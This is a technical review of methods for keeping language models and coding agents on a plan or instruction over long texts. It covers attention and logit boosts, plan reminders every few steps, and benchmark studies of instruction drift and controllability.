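A stronger boost slows fading more but does more damage to the model's predictions. Xiang measured both in Pythia-160m, using α, the exponent for how fast a prompt's influence fades, and perplexity:

| s | α in layer 11 | Rise in perplexity |
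|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% |

The perplexity figures come from Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, where extra attention to the prompt can only worsen the model's predictions. Perplexity should rise less when the text follows the plan. In a small preliminary test on text the model had generated from its own prompts, perplexity rose by 1.3% at s = 0.5 and 8.3% at s = 1, compared with 2.7% and 14.0% on human-written text.

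Xiang then tested whether the boost helps models follow an instruction to answer only in French, over outputs of 2,048 tokens. Without a boost, 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's answers were entirely in French, and at s = 0.5 the share rose to 94%. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share was 84% without a boost and 94% to 100% with one, depending on the boost.

One side effect, which Xiang calls instruction echo, was that the model wrote about the instruction itself. With the 1.5B model, the share of outputs that did this in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The experiment forced the model to keep writing up to a fixed length, and much of the echo was filler produced after the story had ended. Letting the model end naturally would probably reduce the problem. With a plan, the equivalent fault would be a model that starts discussing the outline within a story, or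 announces the next section of a report instead of writing it.

In another test, the 1.5B model wrote a story over eight turns. The user requested each new chapter in English, but the model was supposed to keep answering in French. It could end its replies naturally. Without a boost, 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout. With growing boosts of s = 0.1 and s = 0.25, 84% and 91% did, compared with 84% and 88% for constant boosts of the same average size. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the gap between 78% and 91% is four conversations. Echo in the later turns stayed at its normal level, and replies were about 10% shorter.

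Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps, but that making it grow with the text has no clear advantage. That makes sense for an instruction such as "answer only in French", which applies throughout, but a plan whose steps come in order might give a different result. For the 165-token plan above and a text of 10,000 tokens, a growing boost at s = 0.5 multiplies the plan's weights by 1 at the start and by nearly 8 at the end. A constant boost with the same average would multiply them by about 5 throughout. It would therefore weight the plan more heavily in the opening paragraphs, which could encourage front-loading, and less heavily near the end.

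An instruction to write in French is also easy to maintain with this method. French text already in the output makes the model more likely to continue in French, so a boost during the first few sentences may be enough. An early boost wouldn't be enough for an event planned for a late chapter.

Raising the plan's weight would help only if the model could use the plan's information but was giving it too little weight. Judging by the book model of Zierstek and colleagues, a lack of attention to the plan may not be the problem.

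### Putting the prompt into the first token

The first token of the context is often an attention sink, which means it receives a lot of attention weight but contributes little. *SINKTRACK* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a method, SinkTrack, that stores information about the prompt in this token to make use of the attention it receives. The method doesn't change the attention weights.

The first attempt overwrote part of the token's stored representation with an average of the prompt's features, which made the model produce meaningless text. Blending the average into the existing representation worked better but needed manual tuning. In the final version, the first token's hidden state attends to the full set of prompt features at every fifth layer, while the model processes all other tokens as usual. This happens once, before the model starts writing, so it adds almost no computation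 for each later token.

The SinkTrack abstract reports a gain of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the passage. That gain is over a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, which scored only 58.2%. Asking the question directly scored 78.7% and SinkTrack scored 79.8%, a gain of only 1.1 points. With two other models, SinkTrack's scores on this test were within 0.2 points of those from asking directly.

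The tests also included QuAC, a set of conversations in which later questions build on earlier ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, SinkTrack's gain over direct questions was 5.3 points with only the first question of each conversation, 3.8 with the first two, 2.5 with the first three, and 1.1 on the full set. Liu, Chen and Wang describe SinkTrack's advantage as holding up or widening as conversations get longer, which is true of its gain over step-by-step prompts but not over direct questions. The gains on questions about images were much larger, including 22.8 points over step-by-step prompts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one test.

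None of these tests required a long text or an ordered plan. SinkTrack would also have a weakness with outlines, because it stores the prompt's information once and doesn't update it as the model moves from one plan point to the next.

### Boosting the next section's title

He and colleagues take a narrower approach with GLoBo (Stable Generation via Logits Boosting). Instead of boosting the whole plan, it adds a large bonus to the logits of the tokens in the next section's title, and only when the current section is long enough. The software keeps track of the section number and does the following:

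- Once the current section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then boosts the next title.
- If the model runs more than about 100 tokens past the target without a suitable pause, GLoBo boosts the title anyway.
- Until the last section, it gives the token that ends the text a logit of minus infinity, so the model can't stop early. It also blocks phrases such as "I hope these", with which a chat model tends to wrap up.

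The idea came partly from observing attention during a 40-section diary task. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, attention to the instructions peaked whenever a new section began. In the 3B model, it fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the 7B model, it peaked unusually high at around token 750, just before the model skipped to the last section. He et al. treat these patterns as correlations, but the 7B result shows that a surge of attention to the instructions doesn't guarantee better adherence.

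They tested GLoBo with Qwen2.5-7B on stories of 100 sections:

| Model | Average length in words | Variation between runs, relative to length | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 86.7% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo | 15,651 | 14.0% | 86.7% |

He and colleagues summarise this as a 148% increase in length over the base model and a 69% reduction in variation, but those percentages match the comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, GLoBo made the stories 35 times as long and reduced the relative variation by about 18%. The quality score didn't fall, which is impressive given the large increase in length.

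GLoBo slowed generation from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second, or about 11%. It only counts tokens and changes a few logits, so it doesn't need a second run of the model.

When a plan's points are section titles, GLoBo directly prevents early stopping and skipped sections. It has less control over the text under each title. A model that sees the whole outline could still cover every point in section 1, then write the remaining titles in order with repetitive text beneath them. GLoBo also needs a target length for each section. For texts without titles, He and colleagues instead boost punctuation and line breaks at set lengths, which helps the model keep writing but does not indicate which plan point comes next.

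### Why boosting the whole plan can backfire

A boost to the whole plan applies equally to points the text has already covered, the point it should cover now and points meant for later. Early in the text, this could worsen front-loading. Later, it could make the model repeat points, as in the second half of BART's cookie article.

SPA partly protects against this kind of repetition. Once the article mentions the queue for cookies, the model can predict more sentences about it even with the plan hidden, so the two runs differ less and SPA has less to amplify. An attention boost lacks this protection because it doesn't subtract what the model would predict from the text alone. Neither method protects against moving to a later point too soon, because the text doesn't mention that point yet.

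SPA can avoid this by hiding only the current point in the second run. Suppose the cookie article has covered the queue and should now turn to the people who queue for pay. One possible next token would begin a sentence about them, and another would begin one about food frenzies abroad, which the plan saves for later. With invented logits and w = 1.5:

| Next token leads to | Whole plan visible | Whole plan hidden | Only current point hidden | Boost for whole plan | Boost for current point |
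|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid queuers | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Frenzies abroad | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Boosting the whole plan raises both tokens, so the wrong one stays ahead. If only the current point is boosted, the token about the paid queuers rises alone and overtakes the wrong one. The example assumes that hiding one point doesn't change the logit of the other point's token, which would be only roughly true in practice.

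Tian and Zhang's method already lets the user choose which text to boost, but they kept the choice fixed for each task and left changing it during generation to future work. One of their results suggests that boosting less of the text can reduce the benefit. On HumanEval, boosting the full task description raised the share of problems solved by 5.5 points on average, while boosting only the words that programmers had marked as important raised it by 3.7. They suggest that different words matter at different steps, and that seemingly unimportant tokens such as separators also help. A complete plan point is less fragmented than a set of keywords, so boosting one may not have the same problem.

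Attention boosts could also target a single point in an outline. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) discusses raising the weight of one instruction while lowering that of a conflicting one. Applied to an outline, this would mean boosting the current point and suppressing finished and later ones.

DOC's auxiliary model is the closest tested example apart from GLoBo's titles. It put noticeably more of the planned events in the right place, but it had to be trained separately.

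Any method that boosts only the current point also needs a way to identify that point. GLoBo uses length, which is simple, but it moves to the next point even if the section never covered the current one. Checking each passage with a grader, as in a revision loop, would be more reliable but take more computation.

### Access and cost

These methods require different levels of access to the model:

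| Method | What it changes | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA and classifier-free guidance | Output logits | All logits, and a way to hide text | A second run for each token |
| Attention boosts | Attention logits | Inside of the network | A small addition in each steered layer |
| PASTA | Attention in chosen heads | Inside of the network | A search for heads beforehand |
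| SinkTrack | First token's hidden state | Inside of the network | One change before writing |
| GLoBo | Output logits | Logits during generation | About 11% lower speed |

Tian and Zhang report that SPA took 1.27 times as long as the ordinary model on average, but this figure again depends on using SPA only after a failed test. The slowdown would be greater for a long text with the boost always on. Running both versions at the same time would save time but use about twice the memory.

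All of this is practical with open models, where a developer can change the software that generates the text. Users of a service that returns only finished text can influence the plan's weight only through what they put in the context and where they put it.

With an open model, GLoBo is a sensible first choice for a text with fixed section titles and known lengths, because it takes little compute and deals with the most obvious failures. If the sections still leave out planned points, a mild boost to the current point is worth trying. The developer should measure repeated and premature points as well as missing ones, because the boost may add a missing point in the wrong place.

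## Repeating the plan during long agent tasks

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file, and the software around it carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model then chooses its next action. The plan is usually in the instructions at the start, and the user or the software can repeat it later.

### How the context fills

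Suppose an agent has a 200-token plan for fixing a bug, and each step adds an average of 1,000 tokens to the context. The agent opens files, runs a test that fails, gets a long error message and reasons about the cause. After fifty steps, the plan is 50,000 tokens back, and much of the text after it came from files and tools rather than the model.

This text can also influence what the agent does next. A failed test can lead the agent to make another edit, and that edit can lead it to run another test, whether or not the plan calls for either. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible at the time. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), many agents drifted under pressure from their context, although most of the models did extremely well on tests with a single request.

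Inserting the plan again every five steps would keep the latest copy within about 5,000 tokens of the next action. That should help if models rely most on recent computations, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found. It would also offset dilution. If attention were uniform and the old copies stayed in place, the plan would always receive at least about 4% of it, whereas a single copy would receive only 0.4% by step fifty.

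### A score for following a plan

Hirzel and Jabbarvand tested such reminders with SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run code. Its standard plan has four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run the test again and write further tests of the patch.

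SWE-agent doesn't enforce the plan, so the model can skip phases. Four models each worked on the 500 real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified under eight settings, for a total of 16,000 runs. The settings were the standard plan, no plan, five altered plans, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. A smaller set of runs used SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

Each run gets three scores between 0 and 1:

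- coverage = planned phases that occur / planned phases
- order = longest series of phases that first occur in the planned order / planned phases
- fidelity = planned phases / all different phases, whether in the plan or only in the run

The overall compliance score is the geometric mean of the coverage, order and fidelity scores, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another.

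In one of the printed runs, the agent started writing a reproduction test at step 1, before it had looked at the code. The plan's phases were navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, and the agent began them at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence (1, 8, 10) contains three of the four numbers, so the order score is 3/4. Coverage and fidelity are both 1, so compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91, even though the agent didn't fix the bug.

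Another agent navigated, patched and submitted. Its coverage is 0.5, and its order score is also 0.5 because the formula divides by all four planned phases even when two never happen. Its compliance is 0.63. An omitted phase lowers both coverage and order, so it reduces compliance more than a misplaced phase does.

The scores depend only on which phases occur and where each one begins. An agent that goes through all four phases in ten steps and then makes a hundred aimless edits still gets a perfect 1. The measure can detect missing or misordered phases but not drift within a run, just as a plain checklist can't detect front-loading in an article.

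### Four models under the same plan

In the table, the number before each slash is the average for the issues a model resolved, and the number after it is the average for those it didn't.

| Model | Issues resolved | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
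| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 |

Devstral-small, a model trained for coding, covered nearly every phase. Its fidelity of 0.80 is what one extra phase would produce, and that phase was useful because the model ran the project's existing tests as well as its own. The other three models missed about one phase per run on average, most often reproduction. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more with the plan in runs that resolved the issue, but the differences for the other two models weren't statistically significant.

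Run length doesn't explain the differences between models. Devstral-small followed the plan most closely, even though its runs had about 179 transitions between actions, compared with 21 and 27 for the two DeepSeek models. Compliance had a very weak positive correlation with run size, but this isn't strong evidence against context pressure, since a longer run also has more chances to include every phase at least once.

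On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. Many runs alternated between navigation and patching and never reached validation. This part of the study covered only 31 issues, all of which at least one model had resolved under the standard plan.

All four models are well behind the leaders of late 2026. GPT-5 mini ranks 77th, at 60.8%, on an archived SWE-bench leaderboard from Vals AI. These models' lapses therefore do not show the limits of what current agents can do.

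### Workflows learned in training

When Hirzel and Jabbarvand removed the plan, the models followed their default workflows. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models usually went straight from navigation to a patch.

All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, whose usual approach already resembled the plan, and large for the DeepSeek models, especially R1. R1 had followed the plan least faithfully of the four, so a plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow all of it.

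An incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. With reproduction deleted from the list, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small resolved notably fewer issues, and both reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan. The models apparently treated the list of three remaining phases as an instruction to do only those three, which made them less likely to take a step that would have helped. Deleting validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it used that phase to catch bad patches, but hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway.

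DeepSeek-R1's results are poor evidence about the quality of plans because most of its runs with an altered plan ended early. When the reproduction step was deleted from the plan, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 runs. Even a request to summarise the changes before submitting, which has no bearing on the repair, led to the same failure in 413 runs.

Adding a sensible phase to the plan could also make results worse. When DeepSeek-V3 was told to run the existing tests before navigating, it resolved fewer issues and followed the rest of the plan less closely. The long test output seems to have led the model to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug.

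The reordered plan, which put the patch before the reproduction test, shows most clearly how strong a habit can be. On the issues it resolved, Devstral-small had a coverage of 0.99 and an order score of 0.75. An agent that does all four phases but swaps two of them back gets an order score of 0.75, so Devstral-small must have kept to its usual order in nearly all of those runs.

### Losing the plan or adapting it

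A low compliance score can mean that the agent lost track of its plan, followed a habit, or had a good reason to do something else. The timing of the departure helps distinguish these causes. The DeepSeek models often began with a reproduction test before any navigation, when the context held little besides the instructions, so files and error messages can't have crowded out the plan. Devstral-small's failure to reorder its phases wasn't forgetting either, because it used the same order when it had no plan.

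GPT-5 mini seems to have adapted to the difficulty of the issue. It often skipped reproduction on easy issues, where the description probably includes the bug's location, and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. On easy issues, its compliance was lower when it succeeded (0.75) than when it failed (0.81). On hard issues, its compliance was higher when it succeeded (0.83) than when it failed (0.68). But some issues in the easy group were presumably hard for this model, which would produce both more careful work and more failures.

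Skipping a phase was sometimes the better choice. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini resolved 34 issues that it had failed to resolve with one, and the other models each resolved between 11 and 28. Most of these were luck, since only 4 of the 34, and 31 in total across all four models, held up when checked against repeated runs. When Hirzel and Jabbarvand read through such cases, they found that the agent following the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They point out that it may also have remembered the fix from its training data.

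Results from more recent models support the view that testing is partly a matter of style. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents could choose whether to write tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one in about 83% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 0.6%, but they resolved similar shares of the issues, 74.4% and 71.8% respectively. Measured against the standard plan, GPT-5.2 would appear to keep forgetting two of the phases.

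Late omissions, such as the SWE-bench Pro runs that never reached validation, are therefore the most likely remaining cases of an agent losing the plan. But an agent may also fail to validate because it never had a patch worth validating. A direct test would be to take runs that have reached the same late point and add the plan to some and an irrelevant text of the same length to others. If the missing phase returned only in the runs given the plan, the agent had probably lost it.

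### A reminder every five steps

Hirzel and Jabbarvand didn't run that comparison, but their reminder setting is close to half of it. They report that repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced plan violations and increased the number of resolved issues. They also report better performance on the issues where repeated runs gave consistent results. The improvement fits their earlier suggestion that a growing context makes the plan less salient. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that any new instruction makes a model pause before it submits.

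The compliance scores don't improve for every model. Devstral-small had almost no room for improvement, and its score on unresolved issues went from 0.90 to 0.91. DeepSeek-R1's compliance fell from 0.76 to 0.71 on the issues it resolved and from 0.72 to 0.42 on the others. Both new scores are lower than both old ones, so R1 followed the plan less closely overall, however many issues it resolved. Coverage in its unresolved runs was 0.28, just over one of the four phases, so many of those runs probably ended early. R1 broke down under other prompt changes, and the reminders may have had the same effect. Any general reduction in violations must therefore have come mainly from GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.

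A fixed interval also gives some models many more reminders than others. If transitions are a rough guide to the number of steps, Devstral-small would receive about 35 reminders in a typical run and R1 about four. The study tested only a five-step interval.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

Models might follow a plan more closely if they wrote it themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open models in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* Each model chose a way of planning, wrote a plan for the task, and then worked one action at a time with the plan in its context. A program matched the plan's steps to the model's actions and counted the plan as followed only if every step it could check happened in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between.

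| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (a simulated household) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents kept long plans less often than short ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen kept 22.3% of its plans with four or five steps, 13.6% of those with six or seven, and 5.9% of those with eight to ten. A constant failure rate per step would produce nearly the same figures, so they don't show that the plan lost influence as the task went on. An agent that carried out each step 73% of the time, wherever it came in the plan, would keep about 24%, 13% and 6%. In ALFWorld, the decline was much steeper than a constant rate would produce. Gemma kept 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps and only 4.8% of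 those with six or seven. Its failure rate per step was therefore higher in the longer plans, though this may be partly because models write longer plans for harder tasks.

Oota and colleagues then used a separate program to enforce the plan. Depending on the type of plan, the program ran the steps in order, revised the remaining steps after each result, or passed subgoals to different workers. Compared with leaving the plan in the context as advice, this raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

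Part of that gain comes from attempting each task several times. On ALFWorld, the most successful type was a search that writes several plans, carries out each one, and has a judge pick the best result. This would raise the success rate even if the agent followed each plan no better than before. The gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the most successful type split the task into subgoals, is smaller but probably better evidence about plans.

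### Drift that levels off in conversation

Repeating the plan would be less urgent if drift stopped by itself. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that it did in short conversations. They had small open models play customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. At each turn, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a customer who sticks to the goal. The divergence fluctuated within a band instead of growing.

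To describe this, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

Here D is the current divergence. If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high, and its average change is zero at the resting level, −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated resting level is 20.4.

Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a restoring force. But unrelated random values around a fixed average would also give a b of −1, because an ordinary value tends to follow an unusually high one. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. The data support a stable level over these few turns, but they don't show that anything pulls the model back to its goal.

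Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the divergence by 6% to 12%, averaged over all turns. Another model's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns was probably larger. In some cases the divergence began to rise again after a reminder. The estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent fall.

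In another test, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three academic bullet points of 100 to 130 words while the user asked for a more conversational style. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160. After a reminder at turn 4, it wrote 125, back within the required range.

These conversations lasted about ten turns at most, far shorter than a long software task, and their goal stayed the same. An agent following an ordered plan has to do something new at each stage, so it could miss a late phase altogether even if its divergence never rose.

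### Task lists in files

Some developers keep the plan in a file. DAPLab's *vibe coding needs policy enforcement* (2026), from a group at Columbia University, describes an agent that writes its steps in a separate file and must review, test and tick off each one before starting the next. The company Dailybot describes a similar arrangement in *how we run long horizon agent work*, where a task counts as finished only when its tests pass. Neither includes a controlled comparison.

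Such a list should help because the plan returns to the most recent tokens whenever the agent opens or updates the file. The ticks also record which points are finished, much like the checklist in the recipe network of Kiddon and colleagues.

Saving the plan in a file also keeps it available if it is lost from the context. In a long run, the software may cut or summarise older text to make room, and the plan can disappear with it. The agent can still read the file, even if it starts again with an empty context.

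An agent can mistakenly tick off a patch as validated, so it is safer to rely on tests that the software runs, where they exist. DAPLab warns that the rules and preferences stored in the files can also grow until they conflict, with nothing to indicate which the agent should follow.

### How often, how much and at what cost

Repeating a short plan adds little to the amount of text the model processes. In the fifty-step run described earlier, the model rereads its whole context at every step, for a total of about 1.2 million tokens. Nine reminders of 200 tokens, left in place, add about 45,000 tokens, or 4%. Repeating a 5,000-token specification as often would add 1.1 million and nearly double the total. Reusing stored computations reduces the processing in both cases, but the copies still take up room in the context.

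Putting the reminder at the end of the context for a single step and then removing it saves room. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) does this with a separate memory agent, which tracks requirements, earlier attempts and unfinished subgoals. It runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals, and it can add nothing when a reminder would be useless. But each check takes another model call, which for a short plan may well use more compute than repeating the plan every time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trains a supervisor to detect and correct drift during the task, because a check at the end may find the fault only after the agent has wasted a lot of work.

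For a long plan, it is better to repeat only the current point, the remaining points and any rule that must always apply, because repeating finished phases can lead the agent to redo them. One practitioner's story suggests that a short reminder may be enough. The Humans in the Loop's *Making AI Agents Mainstream with Dexter Horthy* describes a planning prompt with more than 85 instructions, including one to get the user's feedback before writing the plan. For about half of users, the agent skipped that step and handed over a finished plan. It followed the instruction when users added one line asking it to work back and forth with them and to start with its open questions and an outline.

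No study here compares different intervals, so five steps is only a starting point. Reminding the agent when it is about to change phase is probably more useful than reminding it after a fixed number of steps. A reminder to validate matters most just before the agent submits, and the software can send one if no test has run since the last edit. This adds only one message and targets the phase that DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip. The reminder should let the agent skip a phase if it gives a reason, so that it can adapt sensibly and those adaptations are easier to recognise afterwards.

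Improving the plan before repeating it can help. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), the agent attempts the task once, condenses what it learned into a short plan, and uses that plan in another attempt. With GPT-5, this gave a 7.2% relative improvement over a strong baseline. It requires at least one extra run per task, which takes far more computation than a reminder, so it makes sense mainly when failure would have serious consequences or the same plan will be used many times.

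## What plan use shows about controlling model behaviour

A model can follow a plan without being controlled by it. Devstral-small mostly went through the phases of Hirzel and Jabbarvand's bug-fixing plan even when it wasn't given the plan. *Controllability* is how reliably a change in the instructions produces the intended change in a model's output without changing anything else. Testing it means changing the instructions and checking whether the output changes as intended, whether that change lasts, and whether anything else changes.

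A plan is harder for a model to follow than an instruction about topic or style. Topic and style instructions apply to every sentence, as do most instructions in a *system prompt*, the text a developer places before a conversation to set the model's behaviour. A plan point applies in only one place, so the earlier text doesn't reinforce it, and the model has to work out when to use it. Following style instructions well is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a plan.

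### Whether an instruction takes effect

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. A value, such as a formality of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, is *reachable* from a given conversation opening if some request produces it. A model is *controllable* over a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. It is *calibrated* if the value it produces matches the value requested. A model that wrote formal text when asked for informal text, and informal text when asked for formal text, would be controllable but badly calibrated.

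The existence of a prompt that produces a desired output is only weak evidence that people can control a model in practice. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that in over 97% of cases, some prompt of at most ten tokens could make a model produce the true next token of a Wikipedia passage, but people might never think to write that prompt.

Cheng and colleagues estimate what is reachable by sampling. They divide the scale into N bins and ignore any bin that the model lands in with a probability below p. The chance of missing one of the other bins is at most δ if the number of samples m is at least N and

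m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten bins, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 51 samples are enough.

In one experiment, three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters wrote stories of a requested formality and were told after each attempt how formal the result was. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the full range of formality within five turns from at least 90% of openings. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could. Larger models did better, but even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without examples missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, whereas random values would miss by 0.33. An equivalent test for plans would be to request the same event in chapter 2, 10 or 18 and record where it happens.

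### Many instructions at once

To follow a long plan, a model also has to follow many instructions at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku fell quickly and levelled off at 7% to 15%. Most errors were words left out entirely.

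A word's position mattered most in medium-length lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists, peaked at 150 to 200 words, and mostly fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 above 300, when models were missing words throughout the list. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position with up to ten instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment with 3 to 20 required words in which GPT-4 favoured the early ones and Llama 3 8B the late ones. Putting the most important instruction first is therefore reasonable for long lists, but it does not reliably help.

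The limits themselves are out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize kept adding more. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and left out nearly half when given 2,000.

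However, keyword instructions are easier to follow than rules that interact, because a keyword can go almost anywhere and rarely interferes with another instruction. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept Python code within a maximum line length 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only style rule. With five other rules in the prompt, their success rates fell to 20% and 2%.

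Kutomanov removed such interactions by having GPT-4o mini replace words in a meaningless text, where no rule affects another. Even then, the model could handle only 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, and about half as many when the replacements were as dense as possible. The number of points in a plan is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty unless we also know how the points interact and how often they apply.

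### A system prompt over eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 keep following instructions throughout a dialog. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one playing the user. Each copy had its own system prompt. One prompt might require replies in French and the other a joyful tone. To test a round, the researchers returned to that point in the finished conversation, replaced the simulated user's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and generated a new reply. A short program then scored the reply from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the probability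 that the reply was in French. The test questions never became part of the conversation, so they couldn't influence later rounds.

The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Across 200 conversations between two chatbots with randomly paired prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt significantly less by the eighth round. It also gradually began following the other chatbot's prompt, which it could infer only from that chatbot's messages.

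Li, Liu and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring π(t), the share of attention on the system prompt, in one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. This share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share would have declined smoothly.

They explain the steps geometrically. In a simplified network, and under an assumption about its weights, the vectors for newly generated tokens stay within the cone formed by the earlier ones. The user's words can point in other directions and widen the cone, so the system prompt takes up a smaller part of it. They prove that the cone would very probably fill the whole space after slightly more than 4D random user tokens, where D is the number of dimensions. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens,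 eight times as many as the model could read. The cone could widen partly before then, but the proof doesn't explain drift within eight rounds.

An outline seems unlikely to keep a level share of attention throughout a book, even though attention stayed level within the replies measured. Those measurements come from one attention head, and eight rounds had to fit into 4,096 tokens, so the average message was at most about 250 tokens long. Xiang also found that a prompt's influence fades within a single passage. The drops between replies may matter more for agents, whose context fills with files and tool results that they didn't write.

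The remedy, *split-softmax*, raises the prompt's share of attention after the network has computed its weights. It multiplies the weights as follows:

- tokens in the system prompt: π(t)^k / π(t)
- all other tokens: (1 − π(t)^k) / (1 − π(t))

The weights still add up to one, and the prompt's share rises from π(t) to π(t)^k. The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values give a stronger boost. The boost also gets stronger as attention to the prompt falls. At k = 0.5, a share of 25% doubles to 50%, while a share of 1% rises tenfold to 10%.

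Stronger settings of split-softmax also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Li, Liu and colleagues compared split-softmax with classifier-free guidance and with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. For the same loss of accuracy, the model followed its instructions at least as well on average with split-softmax as with either alternative. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but then became less effective. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation, but repetition did better late. Since drift is mainly a problem late in a conversation, repetition may be the better choice when the context has room for it.

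### Newer models in longer conversations

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models in 50-turn conversations, using constraints on wording, style, format and length taken from real chats. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% when the user gave a single constraint at the start, by 38% when the user gave three at the start, and by 63% when the user gave the three one after another.

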